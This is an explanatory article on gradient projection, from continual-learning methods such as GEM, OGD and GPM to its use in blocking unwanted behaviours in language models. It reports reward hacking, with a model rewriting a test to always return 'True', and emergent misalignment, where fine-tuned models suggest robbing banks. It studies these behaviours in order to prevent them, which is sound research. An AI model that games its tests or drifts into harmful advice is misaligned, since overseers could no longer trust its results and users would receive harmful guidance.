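# Gradient projection as a way to stop AI models learning unwanted behaviors

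## What it means to block a behavior during training

Gradient projection restricts what a neural network learns from its training data. Training changes a network's internal settings in many small steps, and projection subtracts from each step the part that lies along directions the developer chose beforehand. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another, where it keeps a network from losing old skills as it learns new ones. More recently, researchers have applied it to unwanted behaviors that language models sometimes pick up in training, such as cheating the program that grades them. If the developer knew which direction leads to the cheating, subtracting the part of every step along it might prevent the cheating while the rest of the training went ahead.

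### How training changes a model

A language model computes with a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures how poorly the model does on the training data. In ordinary language-model training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that in fact came next. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Because the gradient points toward higher loss, a training step goes against it:

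new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 1) and η is 0.1, each weight decreases by 0.1.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of general text and then fine-tune it, training it further on something narrower. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a simple version in which developers have no access to the true reward they care about, so they train on a proxy reward. A reply becomes more likely if it scores above the average of several replies to the same prompt, and less likely if it scores below. Both kinds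 of fine-tuning produce a gradient on the weights, so projection can work with either.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources, so many experimenters use LoRA adapters instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction BA, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000, and a rank of one or two was sometimes enough. Thinking Machines, an AI company, finds that LoRA matches full fine-tuning for reinforcement learning even at small ranks.

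### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the intended task. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a small environment to measure it in *Countdown-Code*. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must find an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, it could answer 3 × 7 + 5. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it may edit both. A model that can't or doesn't find the expression can therefore rewrite the test to return "True" for any solution. Khalifa and colleagues count a reply as a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward, which they compute separately and keep out of training, is 0.

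The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on about 15,600 worked examples, of which only about 1.2% happened to contain cheating, and then ran reinforcement learning on the proxy reward. The model hacked on 96% of problems, almost always by overriding the test. When they skipped the examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, the same model did not learn to hack. Reward hacking also occurs outside toy puzzles. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of it in the model cards (the documents that developers publish alongside a model) of several recent frontier models.

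Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after training on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result and extended it to other kinds of bad data. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice, they asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, and its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

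The content of the training examples does not fully explain the effect. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect also does not require changing the weights in many directions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) credits Turner and colleagues with showing that it recurs across model families and datasets, and at every scale of update from full fine-tuning to a rank-one LoRA adapter. Limiting the number of directions in which the weights can change is therefore not enough to prevent the effect, and the choice of directions also matters.

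Blocking these two behaviors poses different problems. Cheating the test earns reward, so reinforcement learning keeps pushing the model toward it as long as the loophole exists. Fitting a set of bad car advice doesn't require the model to learn anything about robbing banks, so the broad behavior looks more like a by-product of learning the narrow one.

### The projection formula

Let g be the gradient and let v be a unit vector, meaning a direction written as a list of numbers whose length is one. The dot product g·v multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and it gives the extent of g along v. The part of g that lies along v is then (g·v)v, and subtracting it leaves

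g′ = g − (g·v)v

The remainder g′ is at right angles to v, because g′·v = g·v − (g·v)(v·v), and v·v is 1.

If g = (1, 1) and v = (1, 2)/√5, where dividing by √5 gives v length one, then g·v = 3/√5 and the part of g along v is (3/5)(1, 2) = (0.6, 1.2). Subtracting this from g leaves g′ = (0.4, −0.2), which is perpendicular to v because 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.

The second entry has changed sign. Ordinary training would lower both weights, but the projected step lowers the first and slightly raises the second, because that is the only way to reduce the loss without moving along v. For a small step, the loss falls by about η(g·g) = 2η without projection and η(g·g′) = 0.2η with it, so projection removes nine-tenths of the improvement. It removes this much because g and v are only about 18 degrees apart, and it would remove nothing if they were at right angles. The amount of wanted learning that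 a block removes therefore depends on how much the wanted and unwanted lessons overlap.

To remove several directions at once, one needs a basis for the subspace they span, that is, for the set of all directions that combinations of them can make. If v₁ to vₖ are unit vectors at right angles to one another (an orthonormal basis), the formula becomes

g′ = g − (g·v₁)v₁ − … − (g·vₖ)vₖ

or g′ = g − VVᵀg, with the basis vectors as the columns of the matrix V. The right angles matter: if two of the vectors overlapped, the formula would subtract their common part twice. Keeping VVᵀg and discarding the rest does the opposite job and confines the step to the subspace.

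The optimizer can change the direction of a projected gradient. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this leaves little more than the signs, so (0.4, −0.2) becomes roughly (1, −1), which is no longer at right angles to (1, 2). An exact projection therefore has to be applied to the final update instead of the raw gradient.

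### Gradients on weights and gradients on activations

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each token position, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The values the network computes along the way are called activations. They depend on the input text, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

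The loss has a gradient with respect to both the weights and the activations, and methods differ in which one they project. For GPT-3, the weight gradient has 175 billion entries, while the activation gradient in the residual stream has 12,288 for each token at each layer. The activation gradient gives the direction in which changing that token's activation vector at that layer would raise the loss fastest. Activations are also easier to link to named traits. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) uses a persona vector for "evil", which is the difference between the model's average activations over evil responses and its average over responses that are not evil.

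If a single layer computes y = Wx and the loss has gradient a with respect to the output y, then the loss's gradient with respect to W is the matrix axᵀ. If we project v out of a, a plain gradient step on W can no longer change the layer's output along v for any input.

In a whole network, projecting a direction v out of the activation gradients weakens one pressure on the model but doesn't guarantee that its activations stop moving along v. Training changes activations by changing weights, and every token position shares the same weights, so the activation at one position also shifts in response to the gradients at all the others. Grant and colleagues derive this shift to first order. If h is the activation at a given position, J is the matrix of its sensitivities to the weights, and J′ and ∇′ are the sensitivities and activation gradient at another position, then the change in h is −η times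 the sum of JJ′ᵀ∇′ over all positions, including h's own, where η is the learning rate. Multiplying by JJ′ᵀ can turn a gradient with no component along v into a change that has one. After a single training step on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found that the actual change in activations had a positive cosine similarity with the negative activation gradient, but the two were not equivalent. Projecting a direction out of the weight gradients does guarantee that the weights don't move along it, at least under plain gradient descent, but it is harder to know how a direction among billions of weights will affect behavior.

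### What projection can be for

The same arithmetic serves quite different purposes, depending on what v stands for.

One purpose is to protect behavior the model has already learned. In continual learning, v comes from the gradient on examples of an old task, and the method removes the part of the new task's gradient that would worsen performance on the old one. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety when a customer fine-tunes a model on data that may contain harmful examples. It computes an alignment gradient on a small trusted set of harmful requests paired with safe answers, so it needs examples of good behavior but no description of the bad behavior. If the customer's gradient has a negative dot product with the alignment gradient, the method projects out the conflicting part. Otherwise, it leaves the customer's gradient unchanged.

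Another approach is to exclude the behavior itself. Here v is a direction along which the unwanted trait grows, and the method removes the component along v from every update. How well this works is limited by how accurately v is estimated. Grant and colleagues tested the approach by removing the component along the "evil" persona vector from the activation gradient at every layer and token.

The remaining use of gradient projection is to confine learning to directions the developer trusts. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train briefly on clean data and extract the main directions of the resulting weight change by singular value decomposition, a standard way of ranking a matrix's directions by size. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of the gradient that lies in the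 span of the top one, five or ten directions. They also scale each direction by its importance, which makes this a weighted projection rather than a pure one. The developer doesn't need to know what the bad behavior looks like to use this method. In a space of a million dimensions, trusting only ten directions blocks the other 999,990. This closes any unforeseen routes to the behavior that lie among them, which would stay open if the developer blocked only ten bad directions, but it also shuts out any wanted skills that lie there.

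### Where the approaches disagree

In all of these uses, projection leaves the loss itself unchanged, so if cheating lowered the loss before, it still does. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven, 2023) stresses that projection changes only the path training takes through the loss landscape, leaving the landscape and its low points as they were.

There are three positions on how to deal with unwanted behaviors that a model would learn in training. The first is to block the behavior, on the view that a well-chosen projection can keep the model from learning it without preventing the wanted learning. The second is to change what the data teach, for example by asking for the unwanted trait in the training prompts so that the model is less likely to absorb it. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company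 Goodfire, argues that if a projection opposes what the data imply, the model will eventually learn it some other way. The third is to let the behavior form in a part of the network set aside for it and delete that part before deployment. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method, and Ward and colleagues have since applied it to reward hacking.

The disagreement is about four questions. Can anyone find the direction through which a model learns a behavior, ideally before it has learned it? Does a block built at the start of training still work thousands of steps later, when the model's internal representations have shifted? If that direction is blocked, does the model learn the same behavior another way? And how much of what the developers wanted the model to learn does the block also prevent?

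## How continual learning uses projection to protect old skills

A neural network that learns one task and then another usually gets much worse at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The gradient measures only how the weights affect the loss on the current examples, so training freely changes weights that the old task depended on. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*. They trained a classifier on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. It classified 78% of test images correctly after learning all the categories together, but only 4% after learning them one after another by ordinary gradient descent.

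Replay protects old skills by mixing stored examples of old tasks into the new training data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the old tasks. Both methods change the loss, while projection methods keep the new task's loss and change the weight updates used to reduce it.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the short calculation behind all of these projection methods. Suppose the weights move by −ηu, where u is the update direction and η is small. Let g_old be the gradient of an old task's loss. The old loss then changes by about −η(g_old·u), so it falls if the dot product is positive and rises if it is negative. If u is at right angles to g_old, the old loss changes only by terms of order η².

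### Gradient Episodic Memory

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed blocking only the steps that would make an old task worse. Their method, GEM, stores some examples from each task. At every training step, it computes the new task's gradient g and, from the stored examples, a gradient gₖ for each old task k. If g·gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task, the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, GEM replaces g with the nearest vector g̃ that meets all the constraints:

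minimize ½‖g̃ − g‖² subject to g̃·gₖ ≥ 0 for every old task k

This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Correcting g for one old task at a time may not solve it, because a correction for one task can create a conflict with another.

The vector g̃ has one entry per weight, or about 1.1 million entries for the network in the GEM paper's object-recognition experiments. But the solution always has the form g̃ = g + v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + …, where none of the numbers vₖ is negative, so GEM only has to find one number per old task, or at most 19 numbers with 20 tasks. If G is the matrix whose rows are the old gradients, the vector v of these numbers minimizes ½vᵀGGᵀv + gᵀGᵀv subject to v ≥ 0.

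For example, let g = (1, 1) and let the gradient of a single old task be (1, −2). Their dot product is −1, so the step would raise the old task's loss. GEM adds a fifth of the old gradient to g and gets (1.2, 0.6), which is at right angles to (1, −2). If the old gradient is (1, 2) instead, the dot product is 3 and GEM leaves g unchanged, because the step helps both tasks. A projection that ignored the sign would still change g to (0.4, −0.2).

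Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose inequalities so that the network could get better at old tasks while learning new ones. Holding its old predictions fixed would also prevent forgetting, but it would make this improvement impossible. They tested GEM on 20 tasks in recognizing handwritten digits, each with the digits rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, average accuracy was 53% with ordinary training and 86% with GEM. With GEM, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of five points as the network learned later ones. The drawback is that GEM has to compute a gradient for every old task at every step.

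Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate constraints with a single one. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, draws a random batch from the stored examples of all old tasks and computes one gradient, g_ref. If g·g_ref is negative, it uses

g̃ = g − (g·g_ref / g_ref·g_ref) g_ref

and otherwise it leaves g unchanged. SafeGrad follows the same rule, with the alignment gradient as g_ref. A-GEM is much faster because it needs no quadratic program, but it only protects the average. One old task can get worse if the others improve enough to make up for it. GEM has the opposite weakness, since it can reject a step that would lower the average old loss because one task would suffer.

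### Orthogonal Gradient Descent and its guarantee

GEM and A-GEM need the old examples throughout training, which is a problem if the data are private or no longer available. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduced OGD, which stores gradients instead. OGD uses gradients of the network's outputs rather than of its loss. The loss gradient for an example is the output gradient multiplied by the output's error, so it shrinks to almost nothing once the network fits the example well. The output gradient still shows which weight changes would change the output.

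After the network has learned task A, OGD samples examples from that task. For each example, it computes the gradient of the correct category's logit, the score the network gives that category before converting scores to probabilities. It makes these gradients orthogonal to one another by subtracting from each one its overlap with those before it. During task B, OGD projects the resulting directions out of every gradient.

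Let w be the weights at the end of task A, f(x; w) the output on a stored example x, and g̃ the projected gradient for task B. After one step, the output is

f(x; w − ηg̃) = f(x; w) − η ∇f(x; w)·g̃ + terms of order η²

The projection makes ∇f(x; w)·g̃ equal to zero. Only terms of order η² remain in the change to f(x; w), so halving the learning rate cuts that change to about a quarter. The loss on task B changes by about −η(g·g̃). Since g is the sum of g̃ and a perpendicular part, g·g̃ equals ‖g̃‖². A small enough step therefore reduces the loss on task B, unless g lies entirely inside the blocked subspace, which makes g̃ zero.

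This guarantee is first-order and holds only for the stored examples and others whose gradients lie in the same subspace. It also weakens as training moves the weights away from w, where the stored gradients were computed. The total change Δw is still orthogonal to those gradients, but the old outputs change by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the distance from w. Taking smaller steps doesn't help if training still covers the same distance. Farajtabar and colleagues argue that the distance can be short, because a large network usually has weights close to w that work for both tasks.

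In "Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning", projection partly protected old skills. A small network learned five digit-recognition tasks in sequence, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order. OGD could store 200 gradients and A-GEM 200 examples. After the last task, accuracy on the first was 61% with ordinary training, 80% with OGD and 86% with A-GEM. A network trained on all the tasks together reached 93%.

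### Blocking the span of old inputs

OGD treats the whole network as one long list of weights. Deciding what to block takes fewer computing resources when done one layer at a time. For a linear layer y = Wx, the weight gradient is axᵀ, where a is the loss gradient with respect to y, so every row is a multiple of the input x. If x = (1, 2) and a = (3, −1), the rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). The gradient for a batch of examples is a sum of such matrices, so each row is a linear combination of the batch's inputs and lies in their span.

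A training step on x therefore changes the layer's output on some other input x′ by

−η(axᵀ)x′ = −η(x·x′)a

A gradient step on one input changes the layer's output on another in proportion to the overlap between the two inputs. Since (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, a step on one doesn't change the output on the other. To protect the outputs on old inputs, we can remove the part of each row of the new gradient that lies in the span of those inputs.

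Zeng and colleagues used this idea in Orthogonal Weights Modification, or OWM. If the columns of A are the old inputs, OWM multiplies the layer's gradient by the matrix

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

in the form that *Generative Feature Replay with Orthogonal Weight Modification for Continual Learning* (2020) gives. The small constant α makes the calculation less sensitive to noise. As α approaches zero, Px approaches zero for every old input x, so the layer's output on x stops changing. OWM updates P as new inputs arrive and doesn't have to store the inputs themselves. When the ImageNet classifier learned its categories one after another with OWM, it reached 75%, compared with 4% without it. Another classifier learned 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters in the same way and reached 93%. In both cases, a network trained beforehand turned the images into features, and OWM trained only the classifier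 that received them. This makes the problem easier, because the inputs to be protected do not shift during training.

Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, extended the approach to all the layers of a deep network. After the network learns a task, their method, GPM, runs a random sample of the task's examples through it and collects the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix R. It ranks the directions in R by singular value decomposition, keeps the smallest number of top directions that together account for a chosen share ε of the matrix's total squared size, and stores them as the columns of M. In later tasks, it replaces each layer's gradient G with

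G′ = G − GMMᵀ

After each new task, it removes the part of that task's inputs that M already covers, finds the main directions in what is left, and adds them to M.

Suppose later training changes a layer's weights by ΔW in total. The layer's output on an old input x becomes Wx + ΔWx. If x lies in the span of M, ΔWx is zero and the output stays the same, no matter how large the training steps were. The next layer then receives the same input as before, and if the same condition holds in every layer, the network's final answer doesn't change. GPM's guarantee is therefore exact for any example whose inputs lie entirely within the stored directions, while OGD's is approximate even for the examples it stores. In practice, a small part of each input lies outside GPM's stored directions, so later training can still change the output and cause some forgetting.

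Saha and colleagues compared the methods on ten scrambled-digit tasks. The last column gives the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, from when the network learned each one to the end of training.

| Method | What it keeps from old tasks | Average accuracy | Change on old tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Examples | 83.4% | −15 points |
| A-GEM | Examples | 83.6% | −14 points |
| OGD | Output gradients | 82.6% | −14 points |
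| OWM | One projection matrix per layer | 90.7% | −1 point |
| GPM | Main input directions per layer | 93.9% | −3 points |

Training on all ten tasks together gave 96.7% accuracy. GPM also needed about 400 times less memory than OGD. On ten object-recognition tasks, using a convolutional network in which every layer was learning, GPM's forgetting rounded to zero. OWM, which had worked well with fixed features, lost 30 percentage points of accuracy on old tasks.

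### Limits and relaxed variants

Memory is the most obvious limit. Each gradient that OGD stores has one entry per weight, so 200 gradients for a model with 7 billion weights would need 2.8 terabytes at two bytes per entry, and every new task adds more. GPM stores far less, but *Beyond Retention* (2026) argues that computing and storing the matrices that define its subspaces is still infeasible for the largest models. It instead uses a small set of sample data to estimate the subspace inside a LoRA adapter.

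The space left for new learning also shrinks. When Saha and colleagues trained a network on five quite different image datasets in turn, GPM had blocked 78% of the gradient space by the end. Once GPM has blocked the whole space, the network can't learn anything more. Lowering ε leaves more room for new learning but causes more forgetting.

Even with plenty of room, the tasks may have no solution in common. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) proves that OGD on linear regression finds weights that solve both the old tasks and the new one if such weights exist. It also describes a case where no such weights exist, and OGD stays at a solution to the first task and makes no progress toward the second.

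Protecting old skills interferes most with learning new ones when tasks share the same inputs. Zeng and colleagues wanted one classifier to judge 40 attributes of the same set of faces, learning one attribute at a time. After the first attribute, OWM would have blocked weight changes in the span of all the face inputs, leaving no way to learn the second. They added a module that combines each face with a signal for the current task, so that the same face produces a different input for each task. According to Hess and colleagues, orthogonal projection methods in general struggle or break down when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially. They add that strict projection rules out further improvement on old tasks, which GEM's inequality constraints allow.

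Researchers have responded by loosening the constraint. One method, TRGP, picks out the old tasks most closely related to the new one and reopens their blocked directions. It stores separate scaling matrices for each task so it can restore the right weights when the network returns to that task. *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that after 20 tasks TRGP needed about 50 times as many parameters as the original network. The paper's own method, ROGO, reopens only the blocked directions that lie close to the new task's main gradient directions, and penalizes large changes along them. The network stays the same size, but its old outputs are no longer fully protected.

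Singh and colleagues instead decide at each training step whether to project. Their method finds the highest cosine similarity between the new gradient and a random sample of stored ones. It accepts the gradient unchanged if this similarity is high, projects it if the similarity is lower, and discards the step if the similarity is very low. The method used about 90% less memory, but on three scrambled-digit tasks it did no better than ordinary training. It can also accept a gradient that closely matches one stored gradient but conflicts with another.

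It is also unclear how much projection adds when old data are available. In preregistered experiments, Hess and colleagues combined replay with projection in the style of GEM and A-GEM and found no clear and consistent benefit.

### Projection in large models in 2026

Developers who fine-tune a language model may want to protect the skills it learned in its original training, but they often have neither the original data nor its gradients. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) cites O-LoRA as an example of orthogonal projection adapted to language models. O-LoRA gives each new task its own LoRA adapter and keeps the adapters orthogonal to one another. This reduces interference among the new tasks but doesn't specifically protect the original skills.

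Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, try to reconstruct the missing pre-training gradients. The original model generates text, and the method measures how far the fine-tuned model's internal representations of that text have drifted from the original model's. It uses the gradient of this drift in place of the pre-training gradient. To find the knowledge most at risk, it takes a trial step on the new task and adjusts the prompt used to generate the text to maximize the drift after that step.

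It then uses both kinds of projection. It removes the part of the new gradient that lies along the stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks, whatever its sign. It projects against the estimated gradient of the original training only when the two conflict, as A-GEM does.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models on 15 language tasks in three different orders. They report that their method improved accuracy by an average of 3.5% and reduced forgetting by 3.7% compared with the best earlier methods. The method also preserved more general knowledge. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Google's Gemma2-9B lost 10.3 points with O-LoRA and 0.9 with the new method. Removing the strict projection from the Qwen3-4B version raised forgetting on the fine-tuning tasks from 6.0 to 10.3 points, while removing the conflict-only projection raised it to 8.7.

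Projection is only partly responsible for these gains, because each update also includes a step that directly reduces drift on the generated text, much as replay would. The method makes every update orthogonal to the stored task gradients, but the six models still lost between 4.4 and 10.5 points on earlier tasks, so orthogonality did not preserve everything those tasks relied on.

*FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by compressing the stored directions. Its optimizer multiplies each update by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves distances between updates, so the optimizer can still use the short vectors to detect conflicting updates. It keeps a limited set of representative directions, reduces the overlap between new updates and these directions, and converts the correction back to full size. On a sequence of photographs, paintings, cartoons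 and sketches, it needed 0.55 megabytes to store its directions, while a replay buffer needed 57.4, and it forgot less than replay with the standard Adam optimizer. When LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, learned ten types of question in turn, total forgetting fell from 18.1 points with AdamW, a variant of Adam, to 7.1 with FOGO. Muon, an optimizer that balances its updates in a similar way but stores no old directions, only reduced forgetting to 17.4, so the stored directions probably account for much of the gain.

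### From preserving a skill to preventing one

In continual learning, the network already has the skill that the developer wants to protect, so the developer can compute the directions to block from examples on which the network's outputs are good. To block a behavior that the model has not yet learned, the developer instead needs either prompts on which the behavior would appear if training went wrong, or sample responses that display it.

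If the developer applies GPM to a good set of prompts, the model's outputs on those prompts will stay close to what they were at the start. A model that didn't cheat on them before won't learn to, but it won't learn anything else on them either. In Countdown-Code, a model might rewrite the test on the same puzzles it is supposed to learn to solve. Freezing its outputs on those puzzles would keep it from learning to solve them as well as from learning to cheat, just as OWM would have kept the face classifier from learning a second attribute.

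Emergent misalignment is a more favorable case. The bad answers appear on prompts such as a request for quick ways to make money, while the training data are about something else, such as car maintenance. The developer wants the model's answers about money to stay the same. However, the developer has to anticipate which prompts will matter. The model's representations of the two kinds of prompt also probably overlap a good deal, so protecting one will remove some of the learning on the other.

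A developer who has sample responses that show the cheating can use a narrower constraint. Let g_bad be the gradient of the loss on these samples, which falls as the model becomes more likely to produce them. An ordinary step against g changes this loss by about −η(g·g_bad), so the step makes the cheating more likely when g·g_bad is positive. The developer can reverse GEM's inequality and require g̃·g_bad ≤ 0, which projects the gradient only when g·g_bad is positive and leaves steps that make the cheating less likely unchanged. This removes one direction for each loss on bad examples, instead of every change in how the model responds to the prompt, so many more directions remain for learning the puzzle. However, the first-order guarantee covers only the sample responses, and there are many ways to write code that overrides a test.

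Projection can also block a direction in a layer's output instead of its input. Projecting the inputs of chosen prompts out of a layer's gradient prevents any change in the layer's output on those prompts. Grant and colleagues instead projected a trait direction, the persona vector for "evil", out of the gradient on the layer's output, which restricts one kind of change on every prompt. This method doesn't require a list of prompts in advance, but it does require a direction that really represents the trait.

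Small failures may also matter more when the aim is to prevent a behavior than when it is to protect a skill. A model that loses three points of accuracy on an old task still has a useful skill. But in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning amplified a trace of cheating in the fine-tuning examples. If a block lets through a small amount of a rewarded behavior, reinforcement learning could amplify that too.

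Unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, falls between preserving old skills and preventing unwanted behaviors. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) applies GPM's kind of projection to the data behind earlier deletions, so that later deletions don't undo them. As in prevention, the goal is for the model to lack something, but the model is already in the state the developer wants to keep, and the developer knows which data define that state. SafeGrad comes closer to this situation by treating safe answers to harmful requests as the old skill to protect. It can then prevent unwanted behavior by preserving existing behavior, but only for requests that resemble those in its trusted set.

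## The case for blocking unwanted behaviors by projection

The main attraction of blocking is that if a developer keeps a dangerous behavior from forming, no one has to find it in the finished model, remove it and check that it is gone. Supporters also expect projection to be precise, removing only the directions in each update that lead to the behavior and leaving the rest to teach the model what the developer wanted.

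### Preventing a trait compared with removing it

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested both prevention and removal on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the model read the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Nadaf used the main differences in the residual stream to define a small persona subspace. After fine-tuning on narrow bad data, 27.7% of the model's answers to broader test questions were misaligned. Projecting the subspace out of the residual stream throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Three attempts to remove the trait by editing the weights after training left it in place.

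This intervention projects both activations and gradients. It replaces the activation h with h − VVᵀh, where the columns of V are a basis for the subspace. Backpropagation applies the same projection to the gradient, so the gradient reaching earlier layers has no component in the subspace. Concept ablation fine-tuning works similarly.

The result supports preventing unwanted behaviors over removing them afterward, but it is much less encouraging about gradient projection and about blocking only the unwanted behavior. Applying the same projection to the weight gradient alone left misalignment at 26.6%, against 26.7% in its control. The version that worked also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data. This doesn't matter when the data are bad advice, but it would if the developer wanted the narrow skill without the broad trait. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports better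 precision with a method that discourages fine-tuning from strengthening a small, fixed set of internal features. The method reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six kinds of training data without hurting performance on the target task, but the misalignment returned when fine-tuning went on for long enough.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect precision. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a step against the projected gradient lowers the loss as fast as any step of the same length can under the constraint, at least to first order. The gradient g is the sum of a part inside the blocked subspace and a part at right angles to it, the projected gradient g⊥. Any permitted direction v of length one is also at right angles to the blocked subspace, so the rate at which the loss changes along v is g·v = g⊥·v. This is most negative,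 at −‖g⊥‖, when v points against g⊥.

Blocking directions reduces the first-order improvement by the same fraction as it reduces the squared length of g. That fraction depends on the overlap between g and the blocked subspace, which has to be measured because real gradients aren't random and a behavior worth blocking is one that the training data push the model toward. If g did point in a random direction among n weights, blocking k directions would remove k/n of its squared length on average, so blocking ten directions out of a billion would lose almost none of the improvement.

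### SafeGrad: protecting existing safety

SafeGrad protects a safe model from harmful examples hidden in a customer's fine-tuning data. At each training step, the algorithm of Yi and colleagues computes g_user from a batch of the customer's data and the alignment gradient g_align from a batch of the trusted set. If the two conflict, it applies A-GEM's projection to g_user to get g′_user. Otherwise g′_user is just g_user. It then updates the weights against

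g_final = g′_user + ρ g_align

where ρ is 1 by default. The last term is SafeGrad's addition to A-GEM. It actively trains the model toward safety at every step, whether or not there was a conflict.

The alignment loss is also unusual. Yi and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each trusted prompt, it compares the probabilities that the original, safe model and the model in training give to every possible next token. The loss is zero if the probabilities are identical. The ordinary fine-tuning loss would instead reward the model for giving a high probability to the words of a stored refusal.

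To check that harmful data really do conflict with safety, Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients for different mixtures of data:

| Share of harmful examples | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

The conflict grows steadily but stays small. Projection removes a fraction of the user gradient's squared length equal to the squared cosine, which is about 2.6% for entirely harmful data and 0.25% when a quarter of the examples are harmful. Performance on the customer's task should therefore barely drop.

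In the main experiments, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples, mostly movie reviews to label as positive or negative, with 5% to 25% harmful examples mixed in. The trusted set had 100 examples. They then gave each model 1,000 harmful prompts. The harmful score is the percentage of replies that another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, flagged as unsafe. SafeInstr, one of the methods they compared, mixes the trusted examples into the customer's data. PTST leaves the safety instruction out of the prompt during fine-tuning and restores it when the model is in use.

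| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% | Average over five mixtures | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 49.36% | 94.29% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 22.84% | 94.22% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 11.70% | 93.39% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.02% | 93.71% |

SafeInstr works about as well as SafeGrad when there is little harmful data, but it does much worse as the amount grows, while SafeGrad's harmful score hardly changes. Its average harmful score was 2.92% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 5.78% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SafeGrad also had higher accuracy than plain fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics problems, 66.2% against 60.0%.

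### How much of SafeGrad's effect comes from projection

SafeGrad differs from plain fine-tuning in two ways, the projection and the added alignment loss, and these are harder to separate than they look. When the gradients conflict, projection adds a positive multiple of g_align to g_user. Call that multiple c:

c = −(g_user·g_align) / ‖g_align‖²

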